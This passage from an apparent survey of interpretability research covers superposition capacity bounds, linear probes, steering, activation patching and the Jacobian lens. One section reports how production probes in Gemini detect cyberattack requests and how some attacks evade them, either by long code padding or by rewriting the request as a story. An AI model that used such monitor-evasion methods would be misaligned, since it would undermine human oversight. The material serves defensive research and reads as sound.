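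Sometimes the architecture determines which changes must be allowed. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves all scores unchanged. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, become (½, 1) and (½, −1), which have a cosine of −0.6. The angle between two keys therefore isn't determined by the function the model computes. Yao and colleagues apply this argument to KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could delete the keys of different tokens in two models that compute the same function. The rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, so it isn't an objection to measuring angles there.

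Assumptions can also change within a single study. In a well-known experiment on refusal, researchers took the difference between two average activation vectors. They added this vector to activations, where its length matters, and they also removed the component of activations along it, where only its direction matters. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but argue that the two together don't establish a single "refusal direction", because the vector plays a different role in each.

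One objection is that training produces a particular model with particular coordinates, so its angles and lengths are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but want researchers to show that such facts hold across training runs before generalising from them. Another objection is that Yao and colleagues only rename known assumptions. They reply that naming an assumption can make a dispute more precise. For instance, researchers who disagree about whether unrelated concepts are at right angles may be using different inner products, and once they name them, they can argue about which one is appropriate.

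## How many features the next layer can read and compute with

If a layer stores features as directions, its width limits how many of them the next layer can use. The limit depends on how many features are active at once, how the next layer decodes them, and whether the result has to be correct for every input or only for most. Reading features takes much less width than computing new ones from them.

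### Reading with any procedure

Suppose a layer of width d holds the sum x = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ for m features, at most k of which are active on any one input. A field of signal processing called compressed sensing studies how to recover such a list of values from a much shorter list of weighted sums. Garg and colleagues take their starting point from its main result, which dates from 2006. If the directions are suitable, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every value exactly. ("Of order" means up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on m or k.)

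From all the lists of feature values that would produce x, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. It can read the third feature in the first section's example, where three features had the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and no weighted sum could read the third. For x = (4, 4), the third feature alone at strength 4 gives a sum of 4, while the first two at strength 4 together give a sum of 8, so the decoder picks the third.

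The result shows that this width is enough, but a width of 2k would also be enough with exact numbers and unlimited computing power. Two different inputs with at most k active features each can differ in at most 2k features, so they can't share a vector if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. Random directions almost always meet this condition. The extra width makes it possible to recover the feature values efficiently.

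### Reading with weighted sums

A neuron can't run that search, because it computes only one weighted sum. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how wide the layer must be if a fixed weighted sum has to give each feature's value within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. This table gives the formulas and their values for a million features with at most 20 active, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant factors:

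| Reader | Width | For m = 1,000,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sum | k log(m/k) is enough | 216 |
| Weighted sums | (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary | 1,440 |
| Weighted sums | k² log m is enough | 5,530 |

If the number of active features, k, is fixed, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the width even if the reader uses only weighted sums. But doubling k then requires roughly four times the width, compared with about twice for the search.

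To show that k² log m is enough, Garg and colleagues set every entry of every direction to 1/√d or −1/√d at random and read each feature with its own direction. If every overlap between two directions is smaller than μ = ε/k, then k active features interfere by less than ε in total. The probability that a given pair overlaps by μ or more is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). The sum over all pairs is less than m²·exp(−dμ²/2), which is at most 1 when d is at least 4 ln(m)/μ². At that width, some choice of directions has no pair that overlaps by μ or more.

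For a million features, 20 active features and an error of 0.5, the overlaps have to stay below 0.5/20 = 0.025. The formula then gives a width of about 88,400, more than 20 times the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Applying the same kind of argument to whole sets of 20 features instead of pairs lowers this to about 42,000. The lower bound has no explicit constant, so it doesn't show how much further the width could fall.

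### Why weighted sums need so much width

The proof of the lower bound starts from a table of the products bᵢ·aⱼ, where bᵢ is the readout direction of feature i. Each entry is the amount that feature j at strength 1 adds to the reading of feature i, so the diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table has rank at most d, which means that all its rows are weighted sums of at most d of them. But a 2003 theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains some that interfere by more than ε/k.

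With the numbers above, "large enough" means about 12,300 features. If every group of that size contains a pair that interferes by more than 0.025, Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, implies that at least 40 million such pairs exist among the million features. So at least one feature's reading receives this much interference from 40 or more others, and at least 20 of those push the reading in the same direction. An input that activates these 20 at full strength shifts the reading by more than 20 × 0.025 = 0.5, which breaks the guarantee.

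Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't improve the order of the bound. As an earlier section showed, a threshold on such a neuron's output is equivalent to a threshold on its weighted sum, so the only possible gain is from needing a yes-or-no output instead of an accurate value. Suppose we scale the readout so that a feature on its own gives 1. An input with no active features gives 0, so the threshold has to lie between 0 and 1. If the layer is too narrow, the same counting argument shows that enough features can interfere to push an inactive feature's reading above 1 or an active feature's reading below 0, so no threshold is right for every input.

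### Every input or the average input

These bounds apply to the worst input, which can be very different from a typical one. At a width of 4,096, 20 random features active at strength 1 typically add only about 0.07 of interference in total. The chance that any of the million readings is off by 0.5 or more is below 1 in 60,000.

A typical feature has 20 others whose overlaps with it are all unusually large and positive. If an input activates exactly those 20, they add about 1.35 to the feature's reading, so it looks more active than one that is actually active. The guarantee has to cover this input, even though it barely affects the average. Such an input would almost never occur if features activated independently, but an attacker could construct it.

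The distinction also explains how ReLU readers can do far better than linear ones on average although both face the same bound. In this example, suppose a reader has to give the values of all million features, and 20 random ones have the value 1:

| Reader | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Always answers zero | 20 |
| Weighted sum with the feature's own direction | about 4,900 |
| The same weighted sum divided by 245 | 19.9 |
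| ReLU neuron with bias −0.3, output divided by 0.7 | about 0.2 |

The weighted sums do badly because nearly a million inactive features each get a small false reading. Dividing by 245 shrinks this error, but it shrinks the active features' readings too, so the best linear reader explains only about 0.4% of the variance. The ReLU neuron explains about 99%, because its bias is more than four times the typical interference and it therefore outputs zero for almost every inactive feature. However, it would miss any feature with a strength below about 0.3. A threshold on the weighted sum could separate active features from inactive ones just as reliably, but the ReLU's output can be used as a value without further processing.

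It is natural to ask whether training could find better directions than random ones. On average there is little room for improvement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that the earlier minimum for squared overlaps between directions also applies to the squared interference under any linear readouts, scaled so that each feature at strength 1 reads as 1. As an average over pairs of features, it is

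(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

For a million features and a width of 4,096, the square root of this floor is 0.0156, which is also the typical overlap between two random directions. In seven tests, random directions came within 0.05% of the floor. So a trained network can come close to the floor without having learned an efficient arrangement.

They also measured 40 published weight matrices: 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the feed-forward layers of one model. All 40 were further from the floor than matching random directions, by 0.55% to 20% of the floor's value. When enough features are active, a threshold on a weighted sum can no longer read every feature correctly on every input, and the published matrices reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.65% of the floor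 in all ten layers compared, so the extra interference probably reflects what the model had learned. It may come partly from related features having similar directions, as in the toy model of Wikipedia text, but the measurements don't test this.

### Representation and readout directions can be nearly at right angles

The lower bound depends only on how readout directions overlap with representation directions, not on how representation directions overlap with each other. In the first section's example, suppose we change the representation direction of "happy" from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1), which is almost parallel to the (1, 0) of "cat". The readout direction (1, −10) still recovers "cat" exactly, and (0, 10) recovers "happy". With cat at 2 and happy at 3, the layer holds (5, 0.3), and the readings are 5 − 3 = 2 and 10 × 0.3 = 3. The two representation directions have a cosine of 0.995, but the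 cosine between each feature's representation and readout directions is only about 0.10.

Garg and colleagues prove that the same can happen with many features at once. A simplified version of their construction starts with directions that work for both representing and reading features, then adds two dimensions. Every representation direction gets the entries λ and 0 in the new dimensions, while every readout direction gets 0 and λ. This doesn't change the dot product of any readout direction with any representation direction, so the readings stay the same. If the original directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, setting λ = 3 makes the cosine between a feature's representation and readout directions 0.1. Any two representation directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout directions.

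Separating a feature's representation and readout directions requires longer vectors, which make errors larger. For example, the readout (1, −10) magnifies any stray activation in the second dimension tenfold. If no representation or readout vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the construction with λ = 3, every vector has length √10, so for small ε the cosine must be at least about 0.1, and the construction reaches this minimum. If every vector has length at most 1, then as the error shrinks to zero, each feature's two directions converge and different features become orthogonal.

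Training methods that penalise large weights may therefore bring a feature's two directions closer together.

### Computing many functions with few neurons

The bounds show that a suitable weighted sum exists for each feature, but a layer of n neurons computes only n weighted sums. Suppose a transformer represents a million features in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, and each feed-forward layer has four times as many neurons, or 16,384. If each neuron read a single feature, the layer would leave more than 98% of the features unread. Garg and colleagues conclude that layers probably do more than extract features one at a time.

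Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how neurons can share the work of computing the logical AND of every pair of m features, each either 0 or 1. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. It is active when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a given pair, we average the outputs of all neurons connected to both features. Suppose 2,000 neurons each connect to each of the 1,000 features with probability 0.1. About 20 neurons are then connected to any given pair. If only features 1 and 2 are active, the averages are:

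- For features 1 and 2, the average is exactly 1, because every neuron connected to both outputs 1.
- For features 1 and 3, it is about 0.1, because a neuron connected to both is active only if it is also connected to feature 2.
- For features 3 and 4, it is about 0.01, because the neuron must also be connected to both 1 and 2.

A threshold of ½ therefore usually gives the right answer for any of the half a million pairs. Guaranteeing a small error for every input takes more neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is enough. This width grows very slowly with m, but Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is already about 25 billion for a million features. If the input features are also in superposition, the required width is roughly √m/ε², times powers of log m.

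Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases also makes all the ANDs readable, so the network doesn't need carefully chosen connections. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are active, the same-sign neurons have larger outputs on average because their weights reinforce each other. When only one feature is active, the two groups cancel on average. A probe that finds an AND may therefore be reading a by-product of random weights.

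A further layer can build on these results only if their errors stay small, and a threshold that separates every yes from every no doesn't guarantee that. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that can each be read with a threshold, although no feed-forward layer can make their AND readable that way, because the gap between yes and no can be arbitrarily small. They suggest alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors by rounding the readings back towards 0 or 1. A network of width d could then compute logical circuits with many layers and a width of roughly d^1.5, on all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the supporting argument is still a proof sketch. In GPT-2, small changes to an activation vector often barely change the output, which Hänni and colleagues count as weak evidence of error correction.

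### A limit on what the weights can specify

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) find a minimum width for an architecture that must be able to compute any list of M ANDs, in any order. Only the weights can store the choice of list, so different lists need different weights.

With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 possible pairs. Specifying an ordered list of 10,000 of them takes about 189,000 bits, or about 71,000 if the order doesn't matter. At 16 bits per weight, 189,000 bits fill about 11,800 weights, or one matrix of about 109 × 109. In general, to compute M features, each from a chosen pair of inputs, the weights need at least order M log M bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers with n × n weights each, and each weight stores a fixed number of bits, it needs at least order √(M log M) neurons. So n neurons can compute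 at most order n²/log n such features, although they can represent exponentially many.

The argument counts only the bits in the weights, so the limit holds for any activation function. It also holds if the network is wrong on some inputs, as long as they make up less than half of the inputs that activate a requested pair. Shi and colleagues explain that other inputs don't count because most pairs aren't on the list, so a network that always answers zero could otherwise be right on most inputs. They also stress that the limit applies to an architecture that can compute any list in the family. A single function may need far fewer neurons.

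Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, using order √M log M neurons. When each input feature takes part in only a few ANDs, they assign each AND a random set of neurons and send both inputs to that set. With a bias of −1, those neurons respond only when both inputs are active, apart from weak interference where sets overlap. Averaging and thresholding then remove the interference, so the outputs are exact and further layers can use them. For inputs that take part in many ANDs, they instead assign a set to each input, as Hänni and colleagues do.

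This construction assumes at most two active features. Allowing up to k active features multiplies the required width by order k·2ᵏ·log m. For k = 20, the factor k·2ᵏ alone is about 21 million, so the construction doesn't realistically describe a layer with 20 active features.

### Why the two results don't conflict

When a network computes all pairs, M is about m²/2. For superposed inputs, Hänni and colleagues need a width of roughly √m, or about M^¼, which is far below Adler and Shavit's minimum of about √M. The widths differ because the two papers study different tasks. "All pairs" is one fixed list, so the weights don't have to record which list was chosen. Shi and colleagues show that Hänni and colleagues' approximate outputs can't explain the difference, because an output with an error below ½ becomes exact after a threshold.

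If a later layer uses particular ANDs, they still have to be selected. In the example with 2,000 neurons, half a million ANDs are readable, but using a specific 10,000 of them means choosing 10,000 sets of readout weights. If those ANDs are to become the next layer's features, that layer's weights have to encode which ones were chosen, and the limit on bits applies to those weights.

### Whether trained toy models compute in superposition

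Both constructions use weights that the researchers designed or analysed, so they don't show what training produces. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2022 toy-model paper included a network that learned to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. When one feature wrongly raised another's output, other neurons pushed that output below zero and a final ReLU set it to zero. Adler and Shavit report that later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found that ordinary gradient descent can produce small networks that give each AND its own set of neurons.

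Braun and colleagues (2025) studied a different task, training 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for each of 100 features. Their network had a lower error than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues (2025) showed that the network's design had changed the task. The network represented its inputs in slightly overlapping directions and passed them directly to the output as well as through the neurons. This was equivalent to adding a linear mixture of other features to each correct answer. Without the mixture, the network no longer had the lower error. Shi and colleagues caution that these tests were single runs without error bars.

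*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the all-pairs AND task and warns that, in experiments of this kind, a hidden layer narrower than the input makes it hard to tell whether a network computes in superposition or has only compressed the computation into fewer neurons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct path to the output and changed the training objective. (Heimersheim also co-authored the two earlier papers.) The network still handled half the features and ignored the rest when trained on the usual squared error, but it handled all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. An error of 1 on one output adds as much to the squared loss as errors of ½ on four outputs, but four times as much to the fourth-power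 loss.

The squared-error result fits the earlier comparison of readers. This network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons. Unlike the absolute-value network, it has no final ReLU to remove small false readings, so sharing neurons may not reduce the average squared error.

In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between 5 and 7 of the 50 neurons and small negative weights, averaging −0.02, to the rest. Each neuron receives large weights from 10 to 12 features. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output. They also rebuilt the network from its pattern of large and small weights, using one value for all the large weights, one for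 all the small weights and one scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for a network that ignores half the features.

This is good evidence of shared computation in one small network, though the network's outputs are consistently too low. Shi and colleagues report that an output typically rises by only 0.81 for each unit it should rise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a way to limit interference on inactive outputs. The task also differs from computing ANDs, so the result doesn't confirm the guarantees that Hänni and colleagues proved, which hold for every input.

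Borobia and colleagues found that the training objective had a similar effect in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons each. Average interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum in networks trained on squared error, and 1.0002 times the minimum in those trained on the fourth power. The number of active features for which threshold readers could work on every input stayed at about 1 with squared error. It rose with width from about 4.5 to 10.5 with the fourth power, close to the 10.8 that the researchers had predicted for their widest networks, but the advantage over untrained directions shrank from 42% to 18%. The fourth power is also an unusual objective. Language models train on cross-entropy, and these experiments don't test which solution cross-entropy would favour.

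## Whether networks use the directions that probes find

A layer can make a feature readable without any later neuron reading it. Researchers usually find readable features with linear probes, and a probe's success shows only that a later neuron could read the feature. To find out whether the network does read it, they have to change the activation vector and see what happens to the output.

### What a linear probe learns

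To train a probe for French text, researchers run the model on texts labelled 1 for French and 0 for other languages, and record one layer's activation vector x for each text. They then look for weights w and a bias b that bring

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

as close as possible to the label y. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. Gradient descent reduces it by adding a small multiple of (y − p)x to the weights for each text, so a French text pulls w towards its own activation vector and a German one pushes w away.

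The sum w·x + b has the same form as a neuron's pre-activation. If we gave the probe's weights and bias to a neuron in the next layer, that neuron would respond to French text (ignoring normalisation). But training the probe doesn't involve the next layer's actual weights. If a layer holds (f, g), a probe can read f perfectly even when every later neuron has a weight of zero on the first entry.

Real layers probably contain a lot of information that nothing reads. Without rounding, every layer's vector identifies the whole prompt, and even random weights can make the logical AND of two features readable.

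### Control tasks and correlated features

A linear probe on a layer with d dimensions can usually fit any labels on d + 1 examples. With 4,096 dimensions, it could sort 4,097 texts perfectly even if we chose the labels by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore test probes on examples left out of training.

This test isn't enough if the same words occur in both sets, because the probe may have learned a label for each word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe to predict it. If the first probe scores 95% on parts of speech and the second scores 90% on the random labels, the first could have earned most of its score by memorising words. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, list several other remedies,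 such as measuring how a probe's accuracy rises with its complexity. They say researchers never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

Control tasks don't solve the problem of correlated features. Suppose a layer stores whether a prompt mentions hacking, but nothing else about whether the user means harm. If 95% of the training prompts that mention hacking are malicious and 95% of the others are harmless, a probe for malice can score 95%. On a test set in which every prompt mentions hacking and half are harmless, the same probe scores 50%. The only way to notice this problem is to test the probe on harmless prompts that mention hacking or malicious prompts that don't.

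### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activation vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The training data included harmless security questions that resemble such requests, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

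Their simplest probe computes w·x for every token and averages the results. A second linear probe keeps a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token, and outputs the highest value that average reaches. The probe they selected for further tests passes each vector through a small ReLU network, weights the tokens by attention, and takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. None of the three probes was trained on very long prompts.

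| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The long attacks hide a harmful request among up to about a million tokens of computer code. The first probe, which averages its readings over all the tokens, misses them. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens gives a reading of 8 and every other token gives −1. The average is 3.5 with 100 other tokens but about −1 with 900,000, so the probe misses the long attack even though each of the request's tokens is as readable as before. The second probe is also linear and catches nearly all the long attacks, so the failure seems to lie in the averaging rather than in the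 activation vectors.

Google DeepMind used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes make about as few errors as a separate language model that checks each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. If the probe passes its least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together make fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error are wide. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

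A monitor only has to predict the label, so it can work well even if the model never uses what the probe reads. Whether the model uses that feature may matter more against attackers. Hiding a feature that the model needs to answer a harmful request may also make the answer worse, but an attacker may be able to change an unneeded feature without affecting the answer. The selected probe isn't a single weighted sum, so its success doesn't show that one neuron could read malicious intent.

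### From readable to used

A probe can show what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation, but it can't show that the network uses the representation. To show use, researchers must specify a change to the activation vector in advance and find that it changes the model's output in the corresponding way. Similarly, on Shi and colleagues' scale of claims about features, a successful probe supports a claim near the low end, and claims near the high end require an intervention.

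The change in output must correspond to the edit, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will alter the output somehow. If researchers change a weekday vector from Monday to Tuesday, the model's answer to "two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Thursday. The Othello edits described earlier met this standard.

### What steering does to a neuron

Steering adds αv to the activation vector, where v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. One common choice for v is the average activation vector on prompts with some property minus the average on prompts without it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is unclear precisely why steering works, but the effect on the next neuron follows from its formula:

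w·(x + αv) + b = z + α(w·v).

If w·v is zero, the neuron's pre-activation stays the same however large α is. Even if w·v is nonzero, a ReLU neuron's output may stay the same until the pre-activation crosses zero.

Suppose two ReLU neurons read a layer with three dimensions. The first has weights (2, −1, 0) and bias −1, and the second has weights (1, 1, 0) and no bias. For the input (0, 1, 0), their pre-activations are −2 and 1. Adding α(1, 0, 0) makes them −2 + 2α and 1 + α, so the second neuron's output rises with any positive α, while the first outputs zero until α exceeds 1. For the input (2, 1, 0), the first neuron's pre-activation is already positive, so its output also rises with any positive α. Adding any multiple of (0, 0, 1) changes neither pre-activation.

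If α is too small to switch any ReLU neuron on or off, and neuron i has the output vector uᵢ, steering changes the layer's output by

α × (sum over active neurons of (wᵢ·v)uᵢ).

Different inputs activate different neurons, so the effect of a steering vector can vary from one input to another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives another reason steering is hard to predict. A difference between activation vectors can mix several concepts whose directions aren't at right angles, so adding it changes more than the intended concept.

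In a transformer with 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 neurons per layer, probably no direction is exactly perpendicular to every neuron's weights. Attention heads also read the residual stream. Even if one layer does not read v, the stream carries it to later layers that may.

### How normalisation changes steering

As an earlier section showed, with normalisation a change at right angles to a neuron's weights can still affect the neuron. Normalisation also limits how far steering can move a pre-activation. Take the stream vector (1, −1, 0, 0) and add α(0, 0, 1, −1). One neuron has the weights (0, 0, 1, −1), so it reads the added direction. Another has the weights (1, −1, 0, 0), at right angles to it. The mean of the entries is always zero, and their standard deviation is √((1 + α²)/2). Dividing by it gives these weighted sums:

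| α | Neuron that reads v, without normalisation | With normalisation | Neuron at right angles to v, without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.68 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.81 | 2 | 0.28 |

With normalisation, the first neuron's weighted sum never exceeds 2.83, while the second neuron's falls towards zero. Very strong steering therefore adds little to the intended effect and shrinks everything else in the vector, which is probably one reason it makes a model's text incoherent.

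### Why the best probe may be a poor steering vector

A feature's readout direction can differ from its representation direction, because the readout has to cancel interference from other features. Steering with a probe's weights can therefore have side effects. In the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, adding the probe's weights for "cat", (1, −1), raises the reading of "cat" by 2 but also lowers the reading of "happy" by 1.

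A probe can also be a poor steering vector because it reads a copy of the feature that later neurons don't read. Suppose a layer holds (2f, f) and later neurons read only the second entry. The shortest weight vector that recovers f is (0.4, 0.2), so training that penalises large weights favours it. This vector points mostly along the first entry, so a step of length 1 in its direction changes the second entry by only 0.45, compared with 1 for a step along (0, 1). The difference between average activation vectors has the same weakness because it also points along (2, 1).

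In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors match the directions that sparse autoencoders find, using 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors, and five layers of the small language model Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla broke each vector down into sparse-autoencoder directions and checked whether the top 20 included one for the right concept. They did in at most 0.4% of cases, which wasn't significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer.

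Vectors made by gradient descent had the largest effects on the model's behaviour but were nearly at right angles to the sparse-autoencoder directions for their concepts. This is less surprising given the steering formula, because gradient descent optimises v for its effect on later neurons, which depends on w·v, and v need not resemble the vector that the model itself adds when the concept is present. Vectors from other methods aligned with some sparse-autoencoder directions, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

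So a steering vector can change behaviour without being the model's own representation of the concept. But the test compares two imperfect tools, and the sparse autoencoders may have lacked a good direction for many of these concepts.

Failed steering is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after the researchers slightly changed which tokens and layers they took the vectors from.

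### Swapping along a direction

Steering can produce activation vectors that no real input would. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying values from another run of the model. Researchers run the model on prompt A, store an activation vector, and insert it while the model processes prompt B. If they suspect that one direction carries a feature, they replace only the part along that direction. For a vector v of length 1, this gives

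x_new = x_B + (v·(x_A − x_B))v.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues warn that patching may change the output in the expected way even though the network doesn't normally use v to carry the feature.

Patching along a direction can make a later neuron seem to read a feature that it doesn't read. Suppose a layer has two entries. The first holds a feature f, either 1 or −1, and no later neuron reads it. A later neuron reads the second entry, which is zero on every ordinary input. The layer then holds (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Suppose we patch A's value into B along v = (0.71, 0.71). The difference between the prompts, (2, 0), has a component of 1.41 along v, so we add (1, 1) to B's activations and get (0, 1). The value the later neuron reads rises from 0 to 1, as if it had been reading f.

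Patching along (1, 0) alone changes only the entry that nothing reads. Patching along (0, 1) changes nothing, because A and B agree there. The effect appears only when v mixes the two directions, so that the difference between A and B in the first entry changes the second entry, which affects the output. A search that chooses v for its effect on the output can find such mixtures in a layer with thousands of dimensions. Makelov and colleagues add that the illusion can also occur with subspaces of more than one dimension.

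Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitively correct explanations can meet it. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how the original experiments trained and tested their directions. The two-entry example shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is. Researchers could check for it by patching only the part of v that later neurons read. The effect should survive if v is a real feature, but it disappears in the example. Isolating that part is much harder with many layers of non-linear readers.

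### What happens when the map can be non-linear

These experiments all use linear directions, but some features may need a more complicated description. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when nonlinear descriptions are allowed. They use a reversible map φ to turn the layer's activation vector into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in a proposed algorithm. They copy those numbers from one run to another, convert the list back into an activation vector, and let the model continue. They then measure how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

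They prove that if φ can be any reversible map, it can make a network match any algorithm for a task perfectly. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that each layer's vector identifies the input, and that every possible answer can be reached from every layer. φ can then work like a lookup table, identifying each input from its vector and assigning it whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can convert the new list into an activation vector that happens to produce the required answer. Such a match is therefore not evidence of how the network works.

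In the experiments, non-linear maps also succeeded on networks that couldn't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Of the Pythia language models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet when the weights were random and untrained, non-linear maps matched models of every size perfectly to the algorithm.

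The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer network used as the map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, including before the first step. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked the model's accuracy during training. Linear maps were informative in this experiment because they failed when the model couldn't do the task. The eight-layer map could apparently perform the computation that the model hadn't yet learned.

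Using only linear maps can also hide information. In a three-layer network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps were much worse at finding the results of the comparisons in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. The limit on what a single neuron can read doesn't settle this choice, because several later layers together can decode more than a single weighted sum can.

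### Directions chosen by their effects

Another approach is to start from the later layers and calculate which directions affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mainly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer and each token t in the vocabulary, they calculate how small changes to the activation vector affect the score of t, now or later in the text. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a vector g_t. Ignoring the final normalisation, adding a small αv then changes the score of t by an average of about

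α(g_t·v).

This is the steering formula with all the later layers in place of one neuron. The method, called the Jacobian lens, therefore finds average readout directions for words that the model might output.

The researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes its output. A better test uses concepts that the model needs but doesn't say. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped the vector's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, so the direction for "spider" probably wasn't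 just encoding the answer "8".

The most direct evidence about probes comes from splitting them. For each unspoken concept, Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation vector over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then approximated this probe with up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions. The approximation accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but it had most of the effect:

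| Part of the probe used for the swap | Answers that changed as expected, out of 90 questions |
|---|---|
| The 10–15% along Jacobian-lens directions | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's Jacobian-lens readings held fixed | 6% |

Most of the probe pointed along directions that mattered little for this task, as in the layer that held (2f, f). The last row suggests that even the rest of the probe worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept along Jacobian-lens directions. The patching illusion is also less likely here, because the researchers first checked that the unspoken concept appeared in the lens on ordinary prompts.

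Many later computations seem to read the same directions. Swapping "France" for "China" in this way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. The swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. Gurnee and colleagues also report that Jacobian-lens directions match the input weights of later components far more broadly than other directions do, as we would expect if those components read them.

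The method therefore finds only some of the directions that later layers read. It covers only concepts that a single token can name, gives mostly meaningless results in the first third of the network, and accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the activation vectors. Averaging over prompts may also miss directions that later layers read only in particular contexts.

A direction that the model uses for one task may play no part in another. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was about equally visible in the lens whatever the question. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when asked to name the language, and changed the author it gave as an example from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results were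 similar across eight passages. Continuing the text in Spanish requires information about the language, so the model presumably read that information from somewhere else for that task.

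## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the directions a network reads

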